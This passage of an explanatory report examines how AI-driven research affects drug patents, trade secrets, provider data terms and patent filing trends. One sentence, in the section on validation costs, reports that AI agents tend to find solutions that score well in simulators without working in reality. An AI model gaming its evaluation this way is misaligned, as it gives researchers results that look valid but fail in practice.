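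Under the present rules, Isomorphic can own drugs through any of its scientists who qualify as inventors. It also works for other drug makers. In January 2024, Eli Lilly agreed to pay Isomorphic $45 million upfront, and Novartis $37.5 million. Together they could owe it about $2.9 billion more if the projects reach set milestones, plus royalties on sales. Henderson, in *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery*, reports that the drug maker paying for AI-driven research typically owns the resulting molecule by contract. A model owner can earn a great deal under such an agreement without owning the molecule, much as Friar proposed for OpenAI.

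Competition can push a model owner towards doing research itself. Suppose the owner of the best model would make only $15 million after costs by running the earlier $50 million project, because it lacks the drug company's data and experience. With no rival, it does better by selling access, which can bring in $39 million after costs. If it competes with the second-best model, selling access brings in only $10 million. It would then prefer to run the project itself, provided it can finish before the drug company does with the rival's model.

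A model owner that competes with its customers may lose some of them. A drug company has good reason not to reveal its plans to a supplier that also develops drugs, and another provider can promise to stay out of drug development. The need for laboratories and clinical trials also limits how many projects a model owner can take on alone.

### Learning from customers' data

A model owner that wanted to enter its customers' markets could learn a lot from how they use its models. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that what the owner learns could help it obtain still more data. Businesses reveal how they work through their prompts, their files and the answers they receive. If the owner uses this information to improve its models, it pulls further ahead of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Customers then depend on the owner more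 and have less power to refuse its requests for data, until it knows enough to sell a competing product.

Dinneen and Vagle consider customers in software, law and finance the most exposed to AI companies taking over their markets, because what these customers type in is close to what they sell. They say it is unclear whether any AI company is doing this now. Their case rests mainly on incentives. Investors have valued AI companies on the expectation of very fast growth, and taking over customers' markets would be one way to achieve it.

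Experience in drug research suggests that pooled data would be valuable. In the MELLODDY project, which Henderson describes, ten drug companies trained a shared model on 2.6 billion confidential data points without showing each other the data. All ten got better predictive models. A provider that could learn from ten competing customers might get a similar benefit without having to share it with them.

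The standard terms forbid much of what Dinneen and Vagle fear. Anthropic may not train models on business customers' content, and OpenAI may not use it to develop or improve its services without the customer's explicit agreement. But Dinneen and Vagle see gaps in this wording. A provider might use prompts to write test questions or train a separate safety classifier, and argue that neither counts as training the model. It might also keep summaries of how customers use the service and argue that these are neither inputs nor outputs.

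Other clauses in the same contracts close part of the gap. Anthropic's terms treat inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. OpenAI's terms allow use only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Dinneen and Vagle recommend a list of permitted uses as a remedy, and OpenAI's customers already have a version of one. Either contract would make it hard for a provider to justify summarising a customer's prompts to plan a rival drug programme. Records about usage have less protection. In its 2024 terms, Google promises not to use paying customers' prompts and responses to improve its products, but puts token counts and performance metrics under separate rules.

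Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Only the provider knows what went into a training run, so a customer may never learn of a breach. Dinneen and Vagle expect breaches to become harder to detect if models start to learn continuously from their users, because the provider would no longer have to store the data.

Even a customer that proves a breach may recover little. Anthropic excludes lost profits and limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the biotechnology company had paid $5,000 in fees and lost a molecule worth $50 million a year, the contract would limit its damages to $5,000. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, restricts how far a company can limit its liability for wilful injury, but not for a simple breach of contract. OpenAI has a similar limit, but it does not apply to wilful misconduct, which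 could include deliberately training on a customer's secrets. A customer of either company might also ask a court to stop the misuse.

The customer could sue for misuse of trade secrets, but it would have to identify each secret precisely. That is possible for the structure of one molecule but much harder for a general understanding of how a company chooses its projects. Dinneen and Vagle doubt that US antitrust law would help either. The provider does not yet compete with the customer when it demands data in return for access, and when it later enters the customer's market, a court will probably view its entry as increasing competition.

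Providers can also change their terms. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* ruled out using customers' content to improve its services, with no exception for customers who agreed. Anthropic may amend its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. For models it designates "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep customers' data for safety reviews, even data from customers it had promised not to retain any from. It says it does not train on this data. Dinneen and Vagle still see the change to data retention as a sign that the owner of a model with no equal can get customers to accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

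Staff who use personal accounts may give a provider more than it could take under a business contract. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may both train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. A chemist who pastes unpublished results into her personal account gets none of the protection her employer negotiated.

Dinneen and Vagle propose outside audits of training data and larger damages for misuse. They also suggest a legal duty like the one on US telephone companies, which need customers' consent to use what they learn from carrying calls for their own marketing. They acknowledge that competition would help too, because a provider with strong rivals cannot easily force customers to share data. A drug company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider sees the prompts.

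Even a complete ban on learning from customers would not prevent a provider from replacing them. Dinneen and Vagle mention start-ups displaced by features that OpenAI added to ChatGPT, but OpenAI could have added those features without the start-ups' data. If general models become good enough at chemistry, the same could happen to a small drug-design company that never shared a prompt with anyone.

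## Whether inventions that cost little to make should be patentable

The biotechnology company expected $50 million a year from a patent on a molecule that cost a few thousand dollars in model use to find. Since patents exist to encourage spending on research, the public may be overpaying when inventing costs almost nothing. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, Gaétan de Rassenfosse (2026) considers this a bigger problem for patent law than the dispute over machine inventors. He argues that when ideas cost little to produce, patents may give their owners a windfall for inventions that would have appeared anyway. But he wants to preserve incentives in industries such as drugs and biotechnology, where bringing an idea to market remains costly.

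### The incentive argument for patents

The usual case for patents rests on five claims:

1. Making an invention costs a lot of money up front.
2. Other people can copy it for much less.
3. Without a patent, copying would push the price down before the inventor had recovered the cost, and nothing else, such as a head start or a public grant, would make up the difference.
4. Some inventions would therefore never appear, or would appear much later.
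5. The public gains more from those inventions than it loses through higher prices on everything under patent.

Copying an invention remains cheap when AI does the research, and may become cheaper. But much of the argument for patents depends on the claim that inventing is expensive up front, which becomes harder to defend. A firm that spent little has little to recover, so a few months' head start may be enough.

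There is little evidence that patents increase invention, even by humans. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, point out that economists have no good natural experiments comparing societies with and without patents, and that people would invent some things out of curiosity even without them. They imagine a machine that invents at no cost. The machine needs no incentive, but the people who build it do, and they might not build it if nobody could patent its inventions. This worry applies more to a model built only to design drugs than to a general-purpose model, whose owner also earns money from programmers and office workers who use it.

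The economist William Nordhaus set out the trade-off in *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969). A longer patent makes more research worth paying for, but it keeps prices high for longer, even on inventions that would have been made under a shorter patent. Each added year tends to lead to fewer extra inventions than the one before, so at some point another year does more harm than good.

Suppose a country's firms produce 100 inventions a year under ten-year patents and would produce 101 under eleven-year patents. While each invention is under patent, its high price shuts out users who would together have gained $4 million a year from it. The eleventh year then costs the public about $400 million and brings one more invention, so it is worthwhile only if that invention is worth at least $400 million. Now suppose AI makes research so cheap that firms would produce 1,000 inventions a year even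 under one-year patents. The eleventh year would then cost the public $4 billion without producing any more inventions.

### How long exclusivity has to last

A simple formula gives the shortest period of exclusivity that lets a firm break even. Suppose the firm spends an amount F up front and then earns a profit of π a year for as long as it has the market to itself. If the interest rate is r, then T years of profit are worth π(1 − e^(−rT))/r today. Setting this equal to F and solving for T gives

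T = −ln(1 − rF/π)/r

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a profit of $100 million a year and an interest rate of 8%, the results are:

| Up-front cost | Exclusivity needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $5 million | About 18 days |
| $400 million | About 4.8 years |
| $1 billion | About 20 years |
| $1.25 billion or more | No period is long enough |

Twenty years of these profits are worth about $998 million today. A firm that spent $5 million would earn back about 200 times that amount, while one that spent $1 billion would roughly break even.

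The formula leaves out the cost of failed projects. If a firm has to try ten projects at $40 million each to get one success, the successful one must recover $400 million, so F should include the cost of all ten.

It also assumes that sales start at once. Suppose the firm spends $400 million now and makes its first sale after eight years of testing. With interest, it then has to recover about $759 million, which takes 11.7 years of sales instead of 4.8. Testing and sales together would use up almost all of a 20-year patent. US law can restore up to five years of the time that drug companies lose to trials and regulatory review.

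By contrast, a head start can cover the cost of a cheap invention without a patent. If rivals need six months to copy the product, the firm earns about $49 million before they arrive. That is nearly ten times a $5 million outlay but only an eighth of a $400 million one.

### Why validation stays expensive

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that cheap hypotheses will just shift the bottleneck to laboratory testing unless somebody invests heavily in testing capacity. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market, which includes the cost of failures and of tying up money for years. Other estimates are lower, some near $1 billion. To recover $2.6 billion over 12 years of sales at 8% interest, a drug would have to earn about $337 million a year.

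Drug development has become more expensive even as the tools have improved. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Researchers call this pattern Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law that computer chips steadily improve. Validation can get cheaper, though, as it has for sequencing a human genome, where the cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

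Tomašev and colleagues consider two alternatives to physical tests. Researchers could search existing data such as medical records, but these mostly establish correlations, and a drug company needs to know what its drug causes. Researchers could also use simulations, but these are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator without working in reality. Both methods can rule out bad candidates before anyone pays for a trial.

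Recruiting volunteers for trials could also take longer if AI produces treatments tailored to small groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to choose from.

Better drug candidates could still reduce the cost of validation per success. Suppose the trials for one molecule cost $200 million and one molecule in five succeeds, so each success costs $1 billion. If AI chose molecules well enough that half succeeded, each success would cost $400 million, even with trial costs unchanged. In the simple formula, the exclusivity needed would fall from about 20 years to under five. The case for long drug patents therefore depends heavily on whether AI improves the success rate in trials.

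### Paying for the testing

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman find the incentive argument for patenting AI inventions inconclusive, but they see a stronger one in commercialisation, the work of turning an invention into a product. If a company pays for trials that show an unprotected molecule works, its rivals can sell the molecule without having paid for trials, so each company would rather wait for another to go first.

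Their main evidence comes from American public research. Before 1980, the US government usually kept the patents on inventions it had funded and licensed them non-exclusively. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% of the federally funded patents that the government let companies keep. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities patent such inventions and license them exclusively, and universities' licensing income rose.

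The comparison probably overstates the effect. Companies had reason to keep the inventions they expected to sell and leave the others to the government. Biotechnology was also growing fast after 1980, so some of the later rise might have happened without the new law. Still, a company probably wouldn't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials if its rivals could use the results for free.

Patents also help inventors sell to companies that can develop their ideas. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman report that licensing deals happened sooner once the United States began publishing patent applications 18 months after filing, because buyers could find inventions for themselves. A company with its own laboratories and factories may do well without patents, because it can develop what its AI models find. A small company without laboratories has to show its idea to somebody who has them.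 Abolishing patents on inventions that cost little to make could therefore favour large companies that do everything themselves.

However, a patent is a clumsy way to pay for validation, because the patent office awards it to whoever files first, often before any serious testing. The owner may not intend to pay for trials, and can charge a company that does.

US law already has a more direct reward. When the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug with a new active ingredient, rivals generally have to wait five years before they can apply to sell a copy that relies on the first company's data. For biological drugs, which come from living cells, the agency may not approve such a copy for 12 years. This protection does not depend on who or what invented the drug. It also gives less control than a patent does, because a rival that pays for its own trials can enter the market sooner. In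 the example with eight years of testing, the company needed 11.7 years of sales to recover $400 million, so the 12-year rule would be just long enough and the five-year rule would be too short.

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman also raise a more radical possibility. If everyone could cheaply find every promising molecule, governments could auction the exclusive right to develop each one, as they auction radio frequencies. If the right brought in profits worth $998 million and testing cost $400 million, a company could bid up to about $598 million, ignoring delay and the risk of failure. The public would receive money that would otherwise go to whoever files for a patent first. But the auction would raise much less if only one company could afford the trials, and that company would still get the exclusive right.

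Another response would be to grant shorter patents for inventions that cost little to make. This would conflict with TRIPS, the trade agreement that sets minimum standards for intellectual property, which requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing. The patent office also doesn't know what an invention cost, and applicants would hide their use of AI if admitting it shortened their protection. When the USPTO introduced an extra review for patents on business methods in 2000, applicants reworded their applications to avoid it. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman add that a company choosing between hiring pharmacologists and buying an AI system should pick whichever works better, without worrying about which kind of patent it will get.

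### How patents on cheap ideas could concentrate ownership

Cheap ideas make it profitable to file patents in bulk. Suppose that one patent in 1,000 on machine-made ideas is worth $10 million and the rest are worthless, for an average of $10,000 each. If an application costs $20,000 to prepare and file, nobody will file. If AI cuts the cost to $3,000, a company can file 1,000 applications for $3 million and expect to get patents worth $10 million. Everyone else must still read the 999 worthless patents and then design around them or risk a lawsuit.

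A large collection of patents can also be worth more than the sum of its individual patents. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman expect that most of what an inventing machine produces will eventually have little value by itself. Its owner might still patent the output because a bigger portfolio discourages rivals. They cite a theoretical model by Choi and Gerlach in which a firm becomes less willing to develop a new product as its rival's portfolio grows.

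A patent thicket exists when many patents cover parts of the same product. Suppose a new battery needs licences from 50 owners, each of whom has a 2% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 64%. Two large manufacturers can often solve this by agreeing not to sue each other, but a start-up with three patents has little to offer in exchange. Thickets also attract firms that make nothing and use patents only to demand payment. A manufacturer cannot threaten to sue these firms in return, because they sell no products that could infringe its patents.

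The public gets the worst deal when a patent covers something that others were about to find. Suppose six laboratories give similar models the same problem, and each would find the same battery additive within three months. The laboratory that files first can exclude the other five for 20 years, even though they needed no help from it. In return, the public gets the additive at most three months sooner. Since early access to the best model can determine who files first, a laboratory that is briefly ahead in AI could stay ahead in products for years.

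One such patent gives its owner control over one additive. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* that a monopoly on technological progress would be different in kind from a monopoly on a particular technology, such as smartphones. A company that filed patents in bulk could come closer to a monopoly on progress if it claimed most of the useful materials in a field before anyone else could. But those patents would expire, and they would not stop rivals from using their own models to look for alternatives. Göpfert and colleagues also note that cheap access to AI for product development could make technical ability more equal around the world.

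### Patent filings so far

Patent filings are growing, but the figures do not yet show a surge in machine-made inventions. WIPO (2026) counted a record 3.9 million applications worldwide in 2025, up 6%, the fastest rise in nearly a decade. Applicants in China filed 1.9 million of these and applicants in the United States filed 489,766, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026).

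Applications through the international system, which companies use to seek protection in several countries, grew much more slowly. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) puts these at 275,900 in 2025, up 0.7%, with average growth of only 0.1% a year since 2020. Companies usually pay for foreign protection only on inventions they expect to be valuable, so much of the worldwide growth may consist of domestic filings for less valuable inventions.

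Many reports of an AI patent boom concern patents on AI itself, such as a method for training a model. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports one such count. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counts patent families for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A patent family groups together filings on the same invention in different countries. The number of new families doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, but only about 9% of the 2025 families had publications in more than one country or region.

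These counts would not include a new molecule that a chemist finds with a chatbot unless the patent also covered the AI method. Nobody has a reliable count of patents on inventions made by AI, because applicants generally do not have to say whether they used it. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman recommend requiring them to. Patents are also published after an 18-month delay, so those published in 2025 mostly reflect research done before the strongest current models existed.

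A company can build a large patent portfolio quickly. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, became the largest owner of generative AI patents with 2,985 families, nearly all filed in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 1,083 filed since 2014. Some of SoftBank's filings may come from an AI contest it has run, whose rules let its intellectual property staff file patents on entrants' ideas. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, so a company can lead in AI without owning many patents.

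### Limits on mass filing

Defenders of the current system reply that fees, examination and the obviousness test already discourage weak patents. Under the US fee schedule of January 2025, a large company paid $2,000 for filing, search and examination, and about $14,500 in renewal fees to keep a patent for its full term. Renewal fees lead owners to give up patents they no longer value, which shortens protection without breaking the 20-year rule. But the fees are too small to make an owner give up a patent that blocks a serious competitor.

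Higher fees could stop bulk filing. In the earlier example, a further $7,000 per application would wipe out the company's expected profit. A university with one good invention would have to pay the same charge, so de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman suggest fees that rise with the size of the owner's portfolio or with each new invention from the same machine. A company could try to avoid these fees by spreading its patents among subsidiaries, so the patent office would have to treat the whole group as one owner.

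The USPTO has so far kept up with the growth in patent applications. Squires (2026), the office's director, testified that it received about 475,000 new applications in the 2025 fiscal year, up 2%. It cut its backlog from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 at the end of that year, and aimed for 688,000 a year later. In April 2026 the USPTO reported that, for the first time in nearly a decade, its examiners had issued more first responses than it had received new applications in the fiscal year to date. It is hiring examiners and giving them AI tools.

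A large increase in filings would erase these gains. If applications doubled while examiners worked at the pace the office planned for 2026, the backlog would grow by about 375,000 a year. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman expect waiting times to lengthen, because the law may require a human to decide each application and patent offices are unlikely to have AI as good as the most advanced applicants have. They suggest the office could certify a machine that reliably produces patentable inventions and then accept its output without full examination. In exchange, the owner might accept a shorter patent term or have to license the patents fairly. They concede that this faster route would probably worsen the problems of large patent portfolios and thickets.

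The USPTO has dealt with a flood of machine-assisted filings before. In the 1990s, DNA sequencing became easy enough for applicants to claim short fragments of genes in bulk, often without knowing what the genes did. The office estimated that one examiner would need more than 90 years to get through its queue. It began to require applicants to explain what the gene was for, and the Federal Circuit upheld this approach in *In re Fisher* (2005). A similar rule for machine-designed molecules could require test results before filing. This would deter people who only have a list of candidates, but it would also favor companies with their own laboratories.

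Courts can limit broad claims too. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected patents on a class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies because Amgen had not explained how to make all of them without extensive trial and error. A company that tests 20 molecules would struggle to claim the million others its model classifies as similar.

The obviousness test, especially in Abbott's stricter version, is the most direct way to prevent patents on things that others would soon have found. But the stricter version could also leave a promising drug without a patent because any good model would have suggested it, even though the drug's trials would cost as much as before. A government that made the test stricter would need another way to pay for those trials, through public funding or longer protection for the trial data.

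## The choice between patenting and secrecy

A company may keep its invention secret if it cannot get a patent or does not trust the one it could get. Companies with strong inventions can also choose secrecy. A patent gives exclusive rights for a fixed term in return for disclosure, while a secret lasts until somebody leaks it, works it out from the product or makes the same discovery independently.

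The choice is hard to reverse. US law bars a patent if the inventor began selling the invention more than a year before filing. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit applied this rule to a company that had sold a sweetener, and the company could no longer patent its manufacturing process even though the process had stayed secret. Publishing a patent application also permanently ends secrecy, even if the patent office later refuses the patent. An applicant who files only in the United States can delay the decision by asking the office not to publish unless it grants the patent.

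### Comparing their value

Suppose an invention earns its owner $1 a year for as long as nobody else can use it. At an interest rate of 8%, a patent that is certain to hold for 20 years is worth (1 − e^(−0.08 × 20))/0.08, or about $9.98 today.

The value of a secret depends on how likely it is to get out. If owners lose secrets of this kind at a yearly rate of λ, a secret lasts 1/λ years on average. At an interest rate of r, a secret that earns $1 a year is worth 1/(r + λ) dollars, because the risk of losing it reduces the value of future profits just as interest does. At 8% interest, a secret that lasts ten years on average has a λ of 0.1 and is worth $5.56.

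The secret is worth more than the patent only if λ, the yearly risk of losing the secret, is below about 2%, which gives it an expected life of more than 49 years. Its expected life has to be so much longer than the patent's because the secret might be lost in the first year, while profits after year 20 add little to its value today.

The comparison changes if a court might strike the patent down:

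| Chance that the patent survives | Value of the patent | Expected life at which a secret is worth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.98 | 49 years |
| 80% | $7.98 | 22 years |
| 50% | $4.99 | 8 years |
| 25% | $2.49 | 3 years |

These figures count a patent that fails as worthless from the start. That understates its value a little, since a doubtful patent may deter rivals until one of them challenges it.

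Doubts about who conceived an AI-assisted invention can push its owner towards secrecy. If a chemist took a model's first answer, her employer might put the patent's chance of surviving at 50% or less. A failed application would also reveal the invention to competitors, who could then use it. The requirement for a human inventor keeps machine-made inventions out of private ownership only if the public finds out about them.

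Rapid progress also makes secrecy more attractive. Suppose better inventions make the yearly profit shrink at a rate of 30% a year. A patent that is certain to survive is then worth $2.63, and a secret with an expected life of ten years is worth $2.08. The secret is worth 79% as much as the patent, up from 56% when profits were steady, because the later years of the patent cover something nearly obsolete. If the patent has an 80% chance of surviving, a secret needs an expected life of only about 10.5 years to match it, rather than the 22 years needed when profits were steady.

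The formula understates the value of secrecy in one respect, because it assumes that profits stop as soon as anyone else learns the secret. If a single rival rediscovers it and also keeps quiet, the two companies can share the market. But the rival might patent the invention instead. US law gives the original company a defence if it can prove that it had used the invention commercially for at least a year before the rival filed. Good records would help. Tomašev and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of an AI system's prompt and experimental plan in a shared ledger, which would prove when an idea existed without revealing it. The company would still need separate evidence that it had used the invention commercially.

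### How AI changes the rate of rediscovery

Suppose five rivals are trying to solve a problem that one company has secretly solved, and each would need 50 years on average. Their combined rate of success is 10% per year, so the secret lasts ten years on average. If AI makes each rival ten times as fast, the secret lasts only one year on average and is worth $0.93 for each dollar of yearly profit. A company that expects this should patent the invention if it can.

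The rivals may also pursue the same ideas. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture" among AI systems built on similar models and trained on the same public data. A discovery that one company's model makes easily would then be easy for the others' models too. But similar models could also miss the same discoveries, so one made by an unusual model, or by a person, might stay secret for longer.

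If a company's private model is much stronger than its rivals' models, the rivals might have almost no chance of finding the same invention until they build a comparable model. If that takes two years and they then rediscover the invention immediately, the secret is worth $1.85, far less than a sound patent. A brief lead in AI is therefore a reason to file patents quickly. Secrecy does better when the lead is long or the patent is weak. If the patent has a 50% chance of surviving, the company would need a lead of about 6.4 years for secrecy to be worth as much.

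Short-lived secrets can still keep a company ahead if it makes new discoveries quickly. A company that makes 100 useful discoveries a year, each of which stays secret for two years on average, will at any time have about 200 that its rivals lack.

Nobody has measured rediscovery rates for inventions made by AI. Software flaws found by people provide some evidence, because those who plan to exploit a flaw keep it secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. A secret with that average life would be worth about $4.45, slightly less than a patent with a 50% chance of surviving. But a software flaw differs from an invention, and current AI models can search for both much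 faster than people could in 2017.

Employees who change jobs are another source of leaks. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor. Courts can punish theft, but the former employer has to connect the theft to the new employer. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not encouraging theft. The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that xAI would later also have had difficulty proving that OpenAI had used anything stolen.

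Automated research may reduce this kind of leak because fewer people need to know the secret. If 500 researchers each have a 0.02% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With ten people supervising AI agents, it falls to 0.2%. But the agents' logs would hold the whole discovery in one place, where a hacker or a dishonest employee could copy it.

### Products and processes

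The rate of loss also depends on whether customers can examine the invention. A rival can buy a coated cutting tool and analyse the coating, and US trade secret law explicitly allows this. If the analysis takes three months, secrecy is worth about 25 cents for each dollar of yearly profit. But the sequence of temperatures that makes the coating stick may leave no trace in the finished tool, so the manufacturer could keep that sequence secret for decades.

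A patent on a process is harder to enforce than a patent on a product, because its owner cannot easily see what happens inside a rival's factory. A company that invents a coating might therefore patent the coating and keep the temperatures used to make it secret. US law would still require the company to describe the best way it knows to make the coating, although courts can no longer invalidate a patent for leaving that out.

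Drug companies have less choice about their molecules. They have to identify the active ingredient to regulators and on the label, so they rely on patents and on the protection of trial data. They can still keep a cheaper manufacturing process secret. Much of what automated research produces may also be processes that can be kept secret, including factory settings, laboratory protocols and methods for training AI models.

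Better analytical tools can make secrecy less useful. In *Innovation without Patents* (2012), the economist Petra Moser studied exhibits at world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. Inventors had patented about 11% of the British exhibits in 1851. Chemical inventors began to patent more after advances such as the periodic table of 1869 made it easier to find out what was in a rival's product. AI that could infer a manufacturing process from the finished product would give companies a similar reason to patent their processes.

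### Evidence on secrecy and disclosure

Many managers have long preferred secrecy to patents. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, draws on a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing, in which managers estimated the share of their innovations for which each form of protection had been effective.

| | New products | New processes |
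|---|---|---|
| Patents | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first to market | 53% | 38% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because companies often combine several methods. Patents did worse for processes than for products, as expected, but secrecy scored equally well for both. One likely reason is that companies also keep products secret while they develop them. Patents did better in the drug industry, where managers rated them effective for about half of new products. The survey measured opinions rather than profits, and it is now more than 30 years old.

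Secrecy may suit a company but slow everyone else's research. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied the US law that introduced publication 18 months after filing. It took effect in November 2000 and made most patents public about two years sooner. They found that US patents then received more citations from later patents, and received them sooner, than European patents on the same inventions, which the law did not affect. They also found signs of less duplicated research. Companies raised their research spending by about 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay they had previously faced before patents became public.

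Patent citations are an imperfect sign of learning, since lawyers and examiners add many of them. But the comparison with European patents on the same inventions makes it unlikely that the US inventions were simply better after 2000. The effect could be larger now, because an AI system can read every published patent in a field. That would benefit the public, but disclosure would also do more harm to the company that files.

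Neither patents nor secrecy encourages companies to reveal failures. A patent describes what worked, and a company can treat a list of failed experiments as a trade secret. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI systems using only public data may repeat experiments that private laboratories have already found to fail. If ten companies with similar models each spend $5 million testing the same useless catalyst, nine of them waste a total of $45 million that they could have saved had the first published its result. AI could write up failures at almost no cost, but a company that spent $5 million on a failed experiment has little reason to help its competitors for free.

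### When a government orders secrecy

A government can also prevent publication against the owner's wishes. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence and other agencies may inspect patent applications. If one of them decides that publication would harm national security, the USPTO must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An applicant who discloses the invention may lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison. The owner can claim compensation for losses caused by the order and for the government's use of the invention. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022.

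The government can issue secrecy orders even when it did not pay for the research. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for a device that encrypted data. The government withdrew the order after the university protested.

Daniel Gross studied an earlier version of the system in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It cancelled nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also led companies to patent less in the affected fields, held back commercial use and reduced follow-on innovation. The government chose the inventions for their military value, so these inventions might have developed differently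 from others even without the orders.

The Act only covers inventions for which someone seeks a patent. A company that uses AI to discover a new method of code-breaking and never files an application avoids this review, although export controls may still limit whom it can tell. Owners of sensitive discoveries therefore have another reason to prefer secrecy, and the government may not learn that these discoveries exist. When the government does issue an order, its agencies can use the invention, and the owner's competitors cannot read about it.

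### Whether a machine's discovery can be a trade secret

US trade secret law does not require an inventor or an author. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily obtain it by proper means. A company can own a trade secret directly. The definition does not exclude a molecule that no human conceived, so secrecy may protect an invention that nobody can patent.

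Trade secret law does not protect information that others can readily obtain, which creates a difficulty similar to the obviousness test in patent law. If a rival could get the same molecule by asking a public model one plain question, a court might decide that the molecule was never legally a secret, even if no rival had yet asked. The owner would have a better case if the answer required unpublished data, an unreleased model or expensive testing. For example, even if anyone could generate a list of 10,000 candidates, which one works could still be a secret.

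A January 2026 ruling shows how a user can lose trade secret protection. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, claimed that OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that these were not trade secrets, because Trinidad had described no measures to keep them secret and had shared them with OpenAI by using ChatGPT. She argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of the output, but Judge Jon Tigar answered that owning information does not make it secret. He also considered it irrelevant whether the terms were unfair, because she had accepted them and disclosed the information.

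The order does not decide whether information made by AI can be a trade secret, since the claim would have failed in the same way if Trinidad had written every word herself. It is also weak authority for harder cases because she had no lawyer, the judge called it "highly improbable" that she had invented major features of ChatGPT, and other courts do not have to follow the decision.

Its reasoning still suggests a risk for people who use consumer accounts. The judge relied on a Supreme Court statement that someone who reveals a secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it. A chemist who pastes her employer's results into a personal account might therefore weaken the employer's case against a competitor as well as against the AI provider. If a business contract requires the provider to keep inputs and outputs confidential, as Anthropic's does, the customer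 can argue that it shared the information under a duty of secrecy, much as it would with an outside laboratory.

### Why OpenAI published its mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI gave away results that many people had spent careers looking for. On 2 October it released a method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that AI models process constantly. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the method multiplies two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, whereas the best method known in 2024 needed about n^2.37. Four days later, OpenAI released 722 math papers generated by AI. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fell into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

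In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it wants the results to advance human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics, but it does not discuss patents or secrecy. The economics suggest that OpenAI gave up little by publishing.

A patent would have been doubtful for two reasons. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on a method of converting numbers between two binary forms because the patent would in effect have covered the mathematics itself. OpenAI might have patented a particular technical use of its method, but only if a human had conceived that use.

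Secrecy would have brought in little money either. Maier notes that the new method does not change practical computing, because the saving is in the number of operations as matrices grow without limit. The yearly profit in the formula for a secret's value would be close to zero, so it would hardly matter how long the secret lasted.

OpenAI also had reason to expect that others might soon find many of the same results. It says the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. A rival with an equally good model could therefore have repeated much of the work cheaply. Some problems cost far more to solve. Tomašev and colleagues describe OpenAI as having used many AI agents, at considerable expense, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

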